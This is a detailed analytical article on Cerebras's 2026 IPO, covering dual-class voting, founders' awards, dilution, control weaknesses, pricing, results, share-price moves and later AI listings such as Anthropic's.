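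| B | 20 | Founders, employees and earlier investors | 185.1 million | 84.6% | 99.2% |
| N | 0 | G42 and a data-centre landlord | 3.7 million | 1.7% | none |

The public's part of the vote is:

*30.0 ÷ (30.0 + 20 × 185.1) = 0.8%*

Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), filed on 4 May, gives the same 99.2% figure for Class B on its first page, so investors could see it before they ordered shares.

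A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, and the owner can also convert it at any time. By 17 June, Cerebras had 92.1 million Class A shares and 130.7 million Class B shares. Class A had grown to 41% of all shares, mostly because Class B holders had converted, but still carried only 3.4% of the votes.

Class B shares carry a majority of the votes as long as they make up more than one twenty-first, or 4.8%, of the voting shares, which is about 10.6 million shares at the June share count. Earlier owners could therefore sell more than nine-tenths of their remaining shares and still outvote everyone else.

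The extra votes have no fixed end date. A founder's Class B shares convert if the founder dies, becomes incapacitated, or has been neither an employee nor a director for six months. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last of four founders (Feldman, Lie, Fricker and James) has left both roles. Any one of them could keep the extra votes in place for decades by staying on the board.

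### The largest holders

The table shows the largest holdings that Cerebras listed in its final prospectus, all of them in Class B shares. The figures for Feldman and Lie include options they could exercise within 60 days of the end of March.

| Holder | Shares | Part of all shares | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, a fund manager | 20.4 million | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| Benchmark, a venture capital firm | 17.6 million | 8.1% | 9.4% |
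| Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm | 15.3 million | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Eclipse, a venture capital firm | 13.5 million | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Alpha Wave, an investment firm | 12.1 million | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Andrew Feldman, chief executive | 10.1 million | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Sean Lie, chief technology officer | 5.3 million | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Partners at Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse, the three firms that led Cerebras's first funding round, sit on the board. Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) reported that Benchmark's stake was worth about $3.2 billion at the IPO price, 12 times what the firm had invested. Fidelity invested much later, paying $700 million in autumn 2025 for 19.3 million shares that were worth $3.6 billion at the IPO price.

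Abu Dhabi also has an indirect link to some of the voting shares. Alpha Wave holds 8.1 million of its Cerebras shares through a fund whose general partner is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Those shares carry about 4% of the votes, while G42's shares carry none.

Officers, directors and holders of more than 5% together have about 50.8% of the votes, which is consistent with Cerebras's table of their holdings. Cerebras also says they own 38.1% of the shares, but their holdings in the table add up to about 44%.

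These holders do not have to vote together. Their agreement on how to choose directors ended with the IPO, and no one person or group controls a majority of the votes. Cerebras therefore cannot use the Nasdaq exemption that lets a "controlled company" operate without a mostly independent board. Feldman has far less power than a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

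That could change, because venture capital funds eventually sell their shares or hand them to their own investors, and those shares then normally lose their extra votes. Feldman and Lie together own about 12.0 million Class B shares, not counting options. If every other Class B holder had converted in June, the two would have held about 53% of the votes with 5% of the shares.

Other rules make the company's leaders hard to replace. Only a third of the directors come up for election each year. Shareholders cannot call a special meeting or act by written consent, and changing some of the company's basic rules takes more than a simple majority. A hostile bidder would need the support of Class B holders even after buying every Class A share.

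### Are the extra votes good for the company?

The usual argument for such shares is that they let managers pursue long projects without fear of a takeover or a revolt by impatient shareholders. Cerebras did pursue a long project, spending years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip that many engineers thought impossible, but it did so as a private company with investors who had chosen to wait. Its history is therefore better evidence for the value of patient investors than for the need for 20 votes a share.

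The main argument against giving founders shares with extra votes is that it separates power from financial risk. A founder with 5% of the shares and half the votes bears only 5% of the loss from a bad decision, and the other shareholders cannot remove that founder.

Research suggests that the benefits fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers and colleagues found that American companies with unequal votes tended to have higher valuations than similar companies when they listed, but lost that advantage within about a decade. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent unequal votes traded at a significant discount to those whose unequal votes had an expiry date. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that permanence caused the discount.

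For Cerebras, the evidence favors extra votes for a limited period over the open-ended arrangement the company chose. A seven-year limit would have protected the founders through the whole initial term of the OpenAI contract.

Cerebras also warns that some stock indexes exclude companies with several share classes, so funds that track those indexes would not buy its stock. This risk shrank in 2023, when S&P dropped its 2017 ban on such companies joining the S&P 500.

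### The founders' awards

In February 2026 the board granted Feldman up to 5.7 million shares and Lie up to 3.3 million, in three equal parts. They will receive the shares only if Cerebras's market value reaches certain levels. The shares would be Class B, so they would add to the founders' votes as well as their wealth.

The market value levels are $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion, averaged over 90 trading days. The prospectus defines market value here as the share price multiplied by the number of Class A shares only, while the $40 billion test in OpenAI's warrant counts all share classes. The table shows the share price needed under each method, using the June share count.

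| Market value | Feldman receives | Lie receives | Price needed, all shares | Price needed, Class A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $331 | $814 |
| $150 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $662 | $1,628 |
| $250 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $1,104 | $2,714 |

If the board applies the definition literally, the targets are very hard to meet now but will get easier as Class B holders convert their shares, even if the share price stays the same. The definition may just be loose drafting, but billions of dollars could depend on it. At $1,104 a share, the full award would be worth $9.9 billion.

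Another flaw in targets based on market value is that a company can raise its market value by issuing more shares. Cerebras will raise the targets if it pays for a large acquisition with shares, but the prospectus describes no similar adjustment for shares sold to raise cash.

The award ties the founders' pay to a large gain for other shareholders. The first target is about 1.8 times what Cerebras was worth at the IPO price, based on the shares outstanding in June. No shares could vest until six months after the IPO, and any still unearned after nine years will lapse. Feldman has to remain chief executive, and Lie has to remain chief technology officer or hold a higher post. The shares were trading below $185 in November, so the founders were probably far from the first target.

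Feldman and Lie also received 1.24 million stock units, worth $229 million at the IPO price, that depend mainly on their staying in their jobs for four or five years. The board granted about two-thirds of them to bring the founders' stakes into line with the top 10% of comparable executives, a generous standard for a company that had never made an operating profit.

### What $185 bought

*Net tangible assets* are what a company owns, excluding things like patents and goodwill, minus what it owes. Cerebras calculated that it would have $6.35 billion in net tangible assets after the IPO, or $29.51 a share. That is $155.49 less than the IPO price, a difference that a prospectus has to disclose as "immediate dilution."

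Before the IPO, the figure was $5.07 a share. The new investors' money raised it by $24.44, so they supplied most of the assets behind each share.

The $29.51 figure is slightly too low because Cerebras counted the 11.4 million shares it sold in early 2026 but not the roughly $1.0 billion it received for them. It used its December balance sheet, which predates the sale. Including that money gives about $34 a share.

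The prospectus also overstates how much more the new investors paid than the old ones. It shows existing shareholders paying $938.6 million, or 14.5% of all the money invested. The $938.6 million equals the company's net tangible assets before the IPO, and looks like a mistake. Cerebras's March balance sheet shows that preferred shares alone had raised about $2.9 billion. On that basis, the new investors supplied about 65% of the money, not 85.5%, for 14% of the shares.

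Net tangible assets leave out the OpenAI contract, the chip design and the engineers, which are the main reasons to buy the shares, so none of this shows that $185 was too much. But if the contract, design and engineers turned out to be worth little, shareholders would have few other assets to fall back on.

### The shares still to come

Dilution more commonly means that each shareholder owns a smaller part of the company when it issues more shares. Cerebras had already promised to issue a great many. The table gives the figures from the prospectus, excluding the Class N shares that Cerebras had already issued.

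| Source of new shares | Maximum number | Price the holder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' options | 28.4 million | $4.97 on average |
| Employees' stock units, including the founders' time-based ones | 15.7 million | nothing |
| Founders' market-value awards | 9.0 million | nothing |
| OpenAI's warrant, if fully earned | 33.4 million | almost nothing |
| Amazon's warrant, if fully earned | 2.7 million | $100 |
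| Total | 89.2 million | |

If Cerebras issued all the shares covered by its options, grants and warrants, the IPO buyers' stake would fall from about 14% to about 10%. Published valuations differ so much because only some count these shares. At $185 a share, Cerebras was worth about $40 billion based on outstanding shares alone, but The Information put it at $56 billion with the unissued shares included. The higher figure is more useful for judging the price, although it assumes that OpenAI and the founders meet all the conditions for receiving their shares.

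Cerebras set aside another 42.7 million shares for future staff awards and 3.6 million for a plan that lets employees buy at a discount. Both pools grow automatically each year. The company may also sell shares to pay for data centres, and it warns that it expects to need "significant additional capital".

The IPO released 4.8 million employee shares. Cerebras withheld 2.2 million of them and planned to pay the employees' tax bills, about $416 million, in cash. This limited dilution but used nearly 8% of the money the IPO raised after fees.

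### Weak financial controls

In May 2026 Cerebras had two *material weaknesses*, which are flaws in a company's checks on its accounts that create a reasonable possibility of a significant error going unnoticed. Such flaws do not mean that the accounts are wrong.

Cerebras had a shortage of accounting expertise, which it had already disclosed in its 2024 filing. The shortage affected its accounting for revenue, inventory and data-centre assets, as well as its administration of shares and options. Cerebras also had poor control over its computer systems, including a failure to separate duties. If one employee can both enter and approve a payment, for example, a mistake or fraud can go unnoticed.

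These weaknesses matter more at Cerebras than at a simpler business because it has to spread OpenAI's fees over several years, subtract the cost of customers' warrants from revenue, and account for a fast-growing number of leased data centres and the machines it puts in them. The errors in the ownership and dilution figures are outside the audited accounts and change little, but a careful review should have caught them.

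Cerebras had not fixed either weakness when it listed. It was hiring accountants and adding new checks, but it could not declare the weaknesses fixed until the checks had run long enough to test. That standard is reasonable, though the company had known about weaknesses of this kind for nearly two years.

### Less disclosure, for now

Cerebras does not need an auditor to assess its financial controls while it remains an "emerging growth company". It can also delay adopting new accounting standards, skip advisory shareholder votes on executives' pay, and disclose less about that pay. The prospectus gives full 2025 pay figures for only three executives, not including the chief financial officer.

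Cerebras (2026) still claimed this status in a filing that August. The company will probably keep it through 2026, since its forecast revenue of up to $960 million is below the $1.235 billion limit. Under the rules in force when Cerebras listed, the status also ends once outside investors hold at least $700 million of its Class A shares, but this test applies only after a company has been reporting publicly for a year. IPO buyers alone paid $5.55 billion, so Cerebras is very likely to lose the status at the end of 2027, even if its revenue is lower than expected.

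Shareholders should therefore get the auditor's first opinion on the controls, along with management's formal assessment, in the annual report for 2027, due in early 2028. By then Cerebras should have delivered about two-thirds of OpenAI's order, if it keeps to the reported schedule.

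## How were the shares priced, and how have they done since?

Cerebras sold its IPO shares at $185 each, 54% above the middle of the range it had first proposed, and they closed at about $311 on their first day. By 30 November 2026 they had fallen to $99.56. Disappointing sales do not explain the fall, because the company beat its own revenue forecasts and raised them twice during those months.

### From $120 to $185

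Cerebras opened its roadshow on 4 May with an offer of 28 million shares at $115 to $125. A week later, Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised this to 30 million shares at $150 to $160. On 13 May the company priced the shares at $185 each, $25 above the top of the raised range.

A company sets a price range to find out what investors will pay. Some funds set a limit, such as 400,000 shares at up to $150 each, and others ask for a number of shares at whatever price the company sets. The banks then add up how many shares investors would buy at each price. Suppose a company offers 10 million shares at $20 to $22, and funds order 60 million at $22, 35 million at $26 and 12 million at $30. The company could sell all its shares at $30, but it will probably choose a price nearer $26. At $30 almost every fund would get all the shares it asked for, so few would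 still want to buy and support the price once trading starts.

Orders are also an unreliable measure of demand, because a fund that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it wants. Raising the price range partway through helps test demand, since funds have to decide whether they still want the shares at the new price. Even then, banks tend to price the shares below the most the orders would support, because funds that reveal strong interest expect a discount in return. IPOs priced above their range therefore often jump on the first day.

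Cerebras responded to the extra demand mostly by raising the offer price rather than selling more shares. The offering would have raised $3.36 billion at the middle of the first price range. It ultimately raised 65% more than that while selling only 7% more shares.

### What the sale raised, and what the first day cost

The basic sum is simple:

*30,000,000 × $185 = $5.55 billion*

The banks also had an option to buy another 4.5 million shares at the IPO price, less their fee. Banks typically sell these extra shares to investors from the start, then buy shares back in the market if the price falls, which helps support it, or use the option if the price rises. Cerebras later reported gross proceeds of $6.4 billion, which matches 34.5 million shares at $185, so the banks must have used the whole option. The company called the offering the largest semiconductor IPO ever.

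After the banks' fees, Cerebras received $6.23 billion. The fees therefore came to about $150 million, or 2.35% of the money raised.

The shares first traded at $350 on 14 May and closed at $311, down 11%. Investors who had received shares at $185 were 68% ahead by the close. Their gain across 34.5 million shares was about $4.3 billion, or 29 times the banks' fees. At $311 a share, Cerebras could have raised the same money by selling about 20.5 million shares, and its earlier owners would have kept another 6% of the company.

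Some of the gain may have gone to people close to the company. Cerebras had asked the banks to reserve up to 5% of the offered shares for long-serving employees and others its managers chose, who could include business contacts, friends and family. If those people bought all 1.5 million reserved shares, they had gained $189 million by the end of the first day of trading.

Cerebras probably could not have sold 34.5 million shares at $311, because that first-day price came from eager buyers competing for the few shares on sale. The $185 IPO price also looks favorable to Cerebras in hindsight. On 30 November, the shares sold in the IPO were worth $3.4 billion, about $2.9 billion less than investors had paid for them.

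### Was it worth $40 billion or $58 billion?

Published valuations of Cerebras differ mainly because only some include the shares it has promised but not yet issued. The table uses the share counts from the prospectus for all three dates, so the November figures are approximate.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $185 | Value at first close, $311 | Value on 30 November, $99.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
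| Outstanding after the IPO | 218.8 million | $40.5 billion | $68.0 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Also counting the banks' extra shares | 223.3 million | $41.3 billion | $69.4 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Also counting all shares promised to staff, OpenAI and Amazon | 312.5 million | $57.8 billion | $97.2 billion | $31.1 billion |

The last row is a maximum, because the founders, OpenAI and Amazon may not meet all the conditions for their shares. The right share count for a buyer is between the last two rows, and it moves toward the last as Cerebras delivers on the contract.

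### Results for 2026

*Core revenue* is the adjusted figure Cerebras has emphasised since listing. It is GAAP revenue minus pass-through revenue (the data-centre costs that customers reimburse) plus the cost of customers' warrants. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, except the loss per share, and some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
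|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Subtract pass-through revenue | −4.1 | −14.5 | −16.3 |
| Add back the cost of customers' warrants | +2.1 | +44.3 | +36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| GAAP net loss | −14.0 | −450.5 | about −160 |
| GAAP loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Expense for staff shares | 9.6 | 377.0 | 155.1 |
| Core net income or loss | −2.5 | −6.9 | +29.8 |

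The figures for the first two quarters come from the company's releases. For the third quarter, 24/7 Wall St. reported the GAAP revenue, the loss per share, the warrant cost and the staff-share expense, and 证券时报 reported the core figures. The pass-through revenue is the difference between the GAAP and core revenue figures. The net loss is the core profit minus the warrant cost and the staff-share expense.

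GAAP revenue fell 7% from the first quarter to the second, while core revenue rose 10%. In the third quarter, GAAP revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier and core revenue was 70% higher.

It also confused reporting on the third quarter. 24/7 Wall St. compared GAAP revenue with analysts' average forecast of $214.7 million and reported a narrow miss. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) compared core revenue with the same forecast and reported a beat. The second comparison is almost certainly right. Cerebras had told analysts to expect core revenue of $214 million to $216 million, so the analysts were evidently forecasting core revenue.

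The same mix-up affected coverage of earnings. Analysts expected a loss of 14 cents a share. 24/7 Wall St. compared that forecast with the GAAP loss of 67 cents, while EconoTimes compared it with the adjusted profit of 12 cents.

That adjusted profit depended on income from outside the business. Wheatley gave an adjusted operating margin of −14%, which means Cerebras lost about $32 million on its operations, even excluding the cost of staff shares and warrants. It had lost $33.6 million on the same basis in the second quarter. To reach a profit of $29.8 million, the company must have had roughly $60 million of other income, most of it probably interest on the money from the IPO. That interest will fall as Cerebras spends the money on data centres.

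### The charge for employees' shares

Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter, and $377.0 million of that was the expense for employees' shares. It had recorded almost no expense for employees' stock units while the units depended on a listing. When the shares listed, it had to record the stock expense for all the work employees had already done.

For example, suppose an employee received 4,000 units worth $20 each, to be earned over four years, and the company listed after three. Under the simplest method, the company would record an expense of $60,000 on the day of the listing and the other $20,000 over the last year. The expense depends on the units' value when the company granted them, so the jump in the share price on 14 May did not increase it.

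Research and development staff accounted for $222.1 million of the $377.0 million. The listing also triggered $22.8 million of employer payroll tax, which Cerebras had to pay in cash.

Cerebras leaves all of this out of its core results. That is reasonable for the one-time catch-up, but the staff-share expense was still $155.1 million in the third quarter. At that rate it would be about $620 million a year, or two-thirds of core revenue, so shareholders who judge the company by its core results are ignoring one of its largest continuing costs.

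### Forecasts that kept rising

| Date of forecast | Core revenue forecast for the quarter | Actual core revenue | Core revenue forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | about $194 million (April to June) | $209.9 million | $855 million to $865 million |
| 12 August | $214 million to $216 million (July to September) | $230.9 million | $880 million to $890 million |
| 12 November | $310 million to $330 million (October to December) | | $940 million to $960 million |

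Cerebras beat its June forecast by 8%, though it issued the forecast with only a week left in the quarter. A lot of revenue may have arrived in the last few days, but the company more likely set a deliberately easy target, since it beat its August forecast by a similar amount.

The November forecast is harder to meet because core revenue would have to rise by about 39% in one quarter, after growing by about 10% in each of the previous two. Analysts had expected about $271 million, 第一财经 reported. Cerebras also forecast a core gross margin of 47% to 49%, while analysts had expected 42.1%.

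Cerebras expects revenue to triple in 2027 to about $2.85 billion, below the $2.92 billion that analysts had already forecast, according to EconoTimes. To get there from $320 million in the last quarter of 2026, it would have to grow by about 35% every quarter and would end 2027 with quarterly revenue above $1 billion. Cerebras already has the contracts, so the difficulty is building and opening the capacity in time.

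### The share price from May to December

The table shows the price at dated points in 2026. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentages.

| Date | Price | Compared with $185 | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $350 | +89% | First trade |
| 14 May | about $390 | +111% | Record high |
| 14 May | about $311 | +68% | First close |
| 13 August | $232.98 | +26% | Early trading after second-quarter results |
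| 29 September | $204.04 | +10% | Average price in an executive's sale |
| 6 November | about $90 | −51% | Close after the post-election sell-off |
| 11 November | about $102 | −45% | Close on the day before third-quarter results |
| 20 November | $82.67 | −55% | Close |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% | Close |

The shares reached their record high on the first day. That high and the closes on November 6 and 11 are derived from EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). The last price is from EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

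The shares fell after each of the first two earnings reports. Wheatley (2026) reported the June drop in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*. In August the shares fell 11% from about $262 in early trading, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras (CBRS) Drops 11% After Q2 2026 Earnings Miss* (2026). That headline describes a miss, while SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) describes good results.

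Forecasts of lower margins could explain both drops. In June, Cerebras forecast that its core operating margin would fall from −2% to around −31% in the next quarter. In August it forecast a fall from −16% to around −24%. Both times the actual margin was much better than forecast. In November the company forecast higher gross margins, and the shares rose about 17% in late trading. The gain did not last, and eight days later the shares were below the $89.01 that private investors had paid in February.

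The steepest fall came in October. An executive sold shares at $204.04 on 29 September, but the highest price in the 30 days to 20 November was $119.31, according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS*, so the shares must have lost more than 40% in about three weeks. Nvidia peaked that month, so a general fall in AI shares cannot explain much of this. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* also noted that Cerebras had dropped sharply before the sell-off in technology shares that followed the US midterm elections in early November.

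A decline in the wider market added to the fall in Cerebras's share price. EconoTimes reported that by the close on 11 November, Nvidia had fallen about 29% from its October peak. Cerebras closed that day about 50% below the price at which the executive sold shares on 29 September, so an investor who had held Nvidia instead would have lost much less.

### When the insiders could sell

A standard lock-up, which bars insiders from selling for 180 days, would have ended on 9 November, counting from the prospectus date. If the last restricted shares were released then, that did not obviously hurt the share price. Cerebras rose 12.7% between the closes on 6 and 11 November, while Nvidia fell 6.9%.

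Cerebras had evidently let some people sell earlier. Johansen (2026) reported in *Insider Selling* that Dhiraj Mallick, the chief operating officer, sold 396,000 shares for $80.8 million on 29 September and kept another 396,000. At the 30 November price, the shares Mallick sold would have fetched $39.4 million. Executives often arrange such sales months ahead, so the sale is not evidence that Mallick expected the price to fall.

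The early release may help explain the fall in October. At first, investors could freely trade only the 34.5 million shares sold in the IPO, about 15% of the total. If many more became available in the early autumn, the extra selling could have pushed the price down without any bad news about the business. By 11 November, average daily trading was about 8 million shares, according to *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Stock Price Up 7.9%* (Ryder, 2026). These figures don't prove that insiders' sales caused the fall.

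The Information described the fall as bad news for employees who "hung on" to their shares, which implies that they could have sold sooner. Some of them were worse off than the share price suggests, because Cerebras valued the shares at about the IPO price when it withheld some to cover income tax. Employees who kept the rest therefore paid tax on nearly twice what the shares were worth in November.

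### What would justify the price?

*Cerebras stürzt 80 % ab* (2026), a German summary of an article on the investment site Seeking Alpha, presents the fall as an "enormous mispricing opportunity". Supporters can point to $26.1 billion of contracted revenue and rising forecasts. Feldman argues that long waits for GPUs and higher GPU costs will help Cerebras sell more hardware.

On that view, the shares no longer look very expensive. At $99.56, the shares outstanding are worth $22.2 billion. Cerebras had about $7.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, after subtracting OpenAI's loan. Subtracting this from the shares' value leaves $14.5 billion for the business, or about five times expected 2027 revenue. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the same calculation gives almost 22 times.

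Sceptics question how much of the revenue will arrive and how profitable it will be. Kansal reported in June that analysts expected strong growth, but that there were questions about whether the wafer design would stay efficient as AI models got larger. Wheatley mentioned concerns that the new cloud deals were small. Worries about OpenAI's spending also weighed on the shares in December.

The table shows roughly what each side has to assume. It gives the share price if all 312.5 million shares existed and investors valued Cerebras at 25 times its annual profit, a fairly ordinary multiple for a growing technology company.

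| Annual revenue | Profit is 10% of revenue | Profit is 20% of revenue | Profit is 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.85 billion (the aim for 2027) | $23 | $46 | $68 |
| $5.3 billion (average for 2028 and 2029 from contracts signed by the end of 2025) | $42 | $85 | $127 |
| $10 billion | $80 | $160 | $240 |

A profit of 20% in the middle row is possible but not easy. At a gross margin of 40%, revenue of $5.3 billion leaves $2.1 billion in gross profit. Operating expenses, including staff shares, were $266.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $1.1 billion a year. Cerebras would make about 20% before tax only if those expenses stopped growing. An investor who expected the shares to be worth $85 at the end of 2029 and wanted a return of 12% a year would pay about $60 now.

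Even at $99.56, investors were paying for more than the contracts Cerebras had when it filed. They were expecting OpenAI to use its option for more capacity, sales to other customers to grow a great deal, or margins to improve well beyond what the OpenAI contract seems likely to provide. Any of these could happen, so $99.56 is defensible for someone who expects one of them. Justifying the IPO price of $185 would take something like $10 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 20%. Justifying the first-day price would take far more, and nothing Cerebras had disclosed by May came close to supporting it.

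The lower share price also means Cerebras would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money. Feldman said in November that the company was considering ways to finance its growth. Raising $3 billion would have required selling about 16 million shares at $185, but would require selling about 30 million at $100. Borrowing would avoid diluting existing shareholders, but Cerebras would owe interest whether or not its new data centres opened on time.

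## Did the Cerebras IPO clear the way for other AI listings?

Cerebras's IPO showed that American investors would pay a high price for a new AI chip company, but it probably had little to do with the larger AI listings that followed. When Cerebras listed, SpaceX had already filed and Anthropic was already talking to banks. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI put off its IPO until 2027. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading, Cerebras's shares had fallen to about half their IPO price.

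### What people expected it to test

In April, news coverage treated the Cerebras filing mainly as a sign that the market for new listings was recovering. Reuters' *Nvidia rival Cerebras discloses US IPO filing as AI boom drives listings* said listings had picked up after a slowdown in March, when geopolitical tensions and falling technology shares put investors off. Analysts expected AI companies to lead the next technology listings.

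Burke claimed on 22 April that the IPO could establish a new AI chip seller on the scale of AMD and perhaps, in the long run, Nvidia. By Burke's figures, Nvidia had 94.4% of the GPU market in early 2025. The $23 billion valuation Burke expected for Cerebras was 45 times its 2025 revenue, while Nvidia traded at 20 to 25 times its own.

On 4 May, the day Cerebras announced its first price range, Lukas Muehlbauer, who studies new listings at the research firm IPOX, told Reuters that the IPO would test "whether public investors are ready to fund high-growth AI infrastructure companies".

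After Cerebras' first day of trading, people began to predict that other companies would go public too. The Axios headline *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) presented this as a possibility. Rick Heitzmann, a partner at the venture capital firm FirstMark, thought the debut would encourage others to "jump in, the water's warm", according to The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake*.

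### The AI companies that listed first

Cerebras was the first dedicated AI chip company to list in the United States since the generative AI boom began. The Next Web also made this claim without limiting it to the United States, but several Chinese AI chip makers had listed the previous winter. The table compares four of them with Cerebras and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

| Company | First day of trading | Exchange | Raised | First-day change |
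|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 28 March 2025 | Nasdaq | $1.5 billion | none |
| Moore Threads | 5 December 2025 | Shanghai | $1.1 billion | +425% |
| MetaX | 17 December 2025 | Shanghai | $0.6 billion | +693% |
| Biren | 2 January 2026 | Hong Kong | $0.7 billion | +76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 8 January 2026 | Hong Kong | $0.5 billion | +8% |
| Cerebras | 14 May 2026 | Nasdaq | $5.55 billion | +68% |

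The gains in Shanghai reflect conditions in China more than the AI chip business in general. Regulators there discourage high IPO prices, and individual investors do much of the trading. American export controls had also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. The gains were far smaller in Hong Kong, where international funds have more influence, and Cerebras's first day of trading looks much like Biren's in Hong Kong.

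CoreWeave had hoped to sell 49 million shares in its IPO at $47 to $55 each, but sold 37.5 million at $40, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy $250 million worth. The shares closed their first day at $40 and passed $180 within three months. The Next Web put the company's value at more than $58 billion in May 2026, roughly three times its value at the IPO price.

Figma, which makes design software, did the opposite. Its shares more than tripled on their first day in July 2025, but by May 2026 they had fallen more than 80%, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. Eric Vishria, a partner at Benchmark, told Morningstar that an IPO is like a professional sports draft, because a good draft day doesn't guarantee a good career. Benchmark owned a large stake in Cerebras and had reason to play down the share price, but the comparison fits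 both CoreWeave and Figma.

### Did investors go on paying?

Demand was clearly strong in May. Bloomberg reported in *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) that the IPO was the year's largest up to then.

David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital had invested in Cerebras a few months earlier, told Morningstar that investors had ordered 20 times as many shares as were on offer. At $185 a share, those orders would total $111 billion, far more than SpaceX raised a month later in what was then the largest IPO ever. Funds often order more shares than they want, so the real demand was probably much lower.

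Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune the next day that the first-day numbers "aren't the real test", and that within a year Cerebras's shares would probably either soar or fall as Figma's did after its IPO.

InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gives a share price of $108.72 in mid-November, six months after the IPO. That was 41% below the IPO price and 65% below the first day's close.

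But $108.72 is only slightly below the $115 to $125 that Cerebras and its banks first proposed, and it is 22% above what private investors paid in February. So public investors had erased almost all of the extra value they added in May, but they had not turned against the company.

Burke's comparison with Nvidia leads to a similar conclusion. At the IPO price, Cerebras's outstanding shares were worth about 80 times its revenue over the latest four quarters. By 30 November they were worth about 29 times, because the share price had fallen and revenue had grown. That is still higher than the multiple Burke gave for Nvidia in April, although Nvidia makes enormous profits and Cerebras loses money on its operations. Investors are willing to buy shares in an AI chip company other than Nvidia, but they no longer value it as if its success were nearly certain.

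### What Nvidia's other challengers did

Most of the start-ups that set out to compete with Nvidia around the same time as Cerebras have either sold themselves or stayed private.

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, had one of the worst results. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but its 2022 revenue was only $2.7 million. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than Graphcore had raised from investors.

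Groq did far better without listing. In September 2025, private investors valued it at $6.9 billion and Cerebras at $8.1 billion. Groq was aiming for about $500 million of revenue that year, close to what Cerebras earned. That December, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Groq continued under a new chief executive. Burke calls the deal a "quasi-acquisition" and sees it as defensive. A licence also draws less scrutiny from competition authorities than buying the whole company would.

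Cerebras's owners may not have done better by going public. On 30 November 2026, the shares that existed before the IPO were worth about $18.8 billion, slightly less than Nvidia paid for Groq's technology a year earlier. They had been worth $58.7 billion at the first day's close, but most of the owners could not sell then. Those owners may still come out ahead if the shares recover, but Groq's investors did not have to wait to learn how they had done.

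SambaNova, valued at more than $5 billion in 2021, was negotiating a sale to Intel in December 2025 for about $1.6 billion, including debt, but the talks broke down. In February 2026 it raised $350 million from a group of investors led by Vista Equity Partners that included Intel. It was still selling fast inference in August.

Etched, which is designing a chip solely for transformers (the type of model behind nearly all chatbots), reportedly raised about $500 million in January 2026 at a valuation of around $5 billion. MatX, a start-up founded by former Google chip engineers, raised a similar amount in February. Both could raise money privately on good terms, so neither urgently needed to list.

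All of these decisions came before Cerebras sold its shares. They show the alternatives to an IPO, but not how rivals responded to this one. If anything, the Groq deal helped Cerebras by showing how much Nvidia would pay for a similar design.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest listings since May have been of companies that buy huge quantities of AI chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became an AI developer in February when it merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models. The table lists the main events for SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI.

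| Date in 2026 | Company | Event | Amount raised or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX | Listed | $75 billion raised |
| June | Anthropic | Filed a confidential draft | |
| 29 June | OpenAI | Reported to be considering a delay to 2027 | |
| 15 September | OpenAI | Altman confirmed the delay | |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Filed publicly | |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Proposed a price of $70 to $78 | up to $64 billion sought |
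| 19 November | Anthropic | Listed at $83 and closed at $97.17 | $81.3 billion raised |
| 1 December | OpenAI | IPO expected in the first half of 2027 | up to $20 billion sought privately |

SpaceX raised about 14 times as much as Cerebras did by selling 30 million shares in its IPO. SpaceX's sale was the largest ever until Anthropic's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

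Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October and chose the same Nasdaq tier as Cerebras, under the ticker ANT. It started its roadshow on 10 November, after the minimum 15-day wait.

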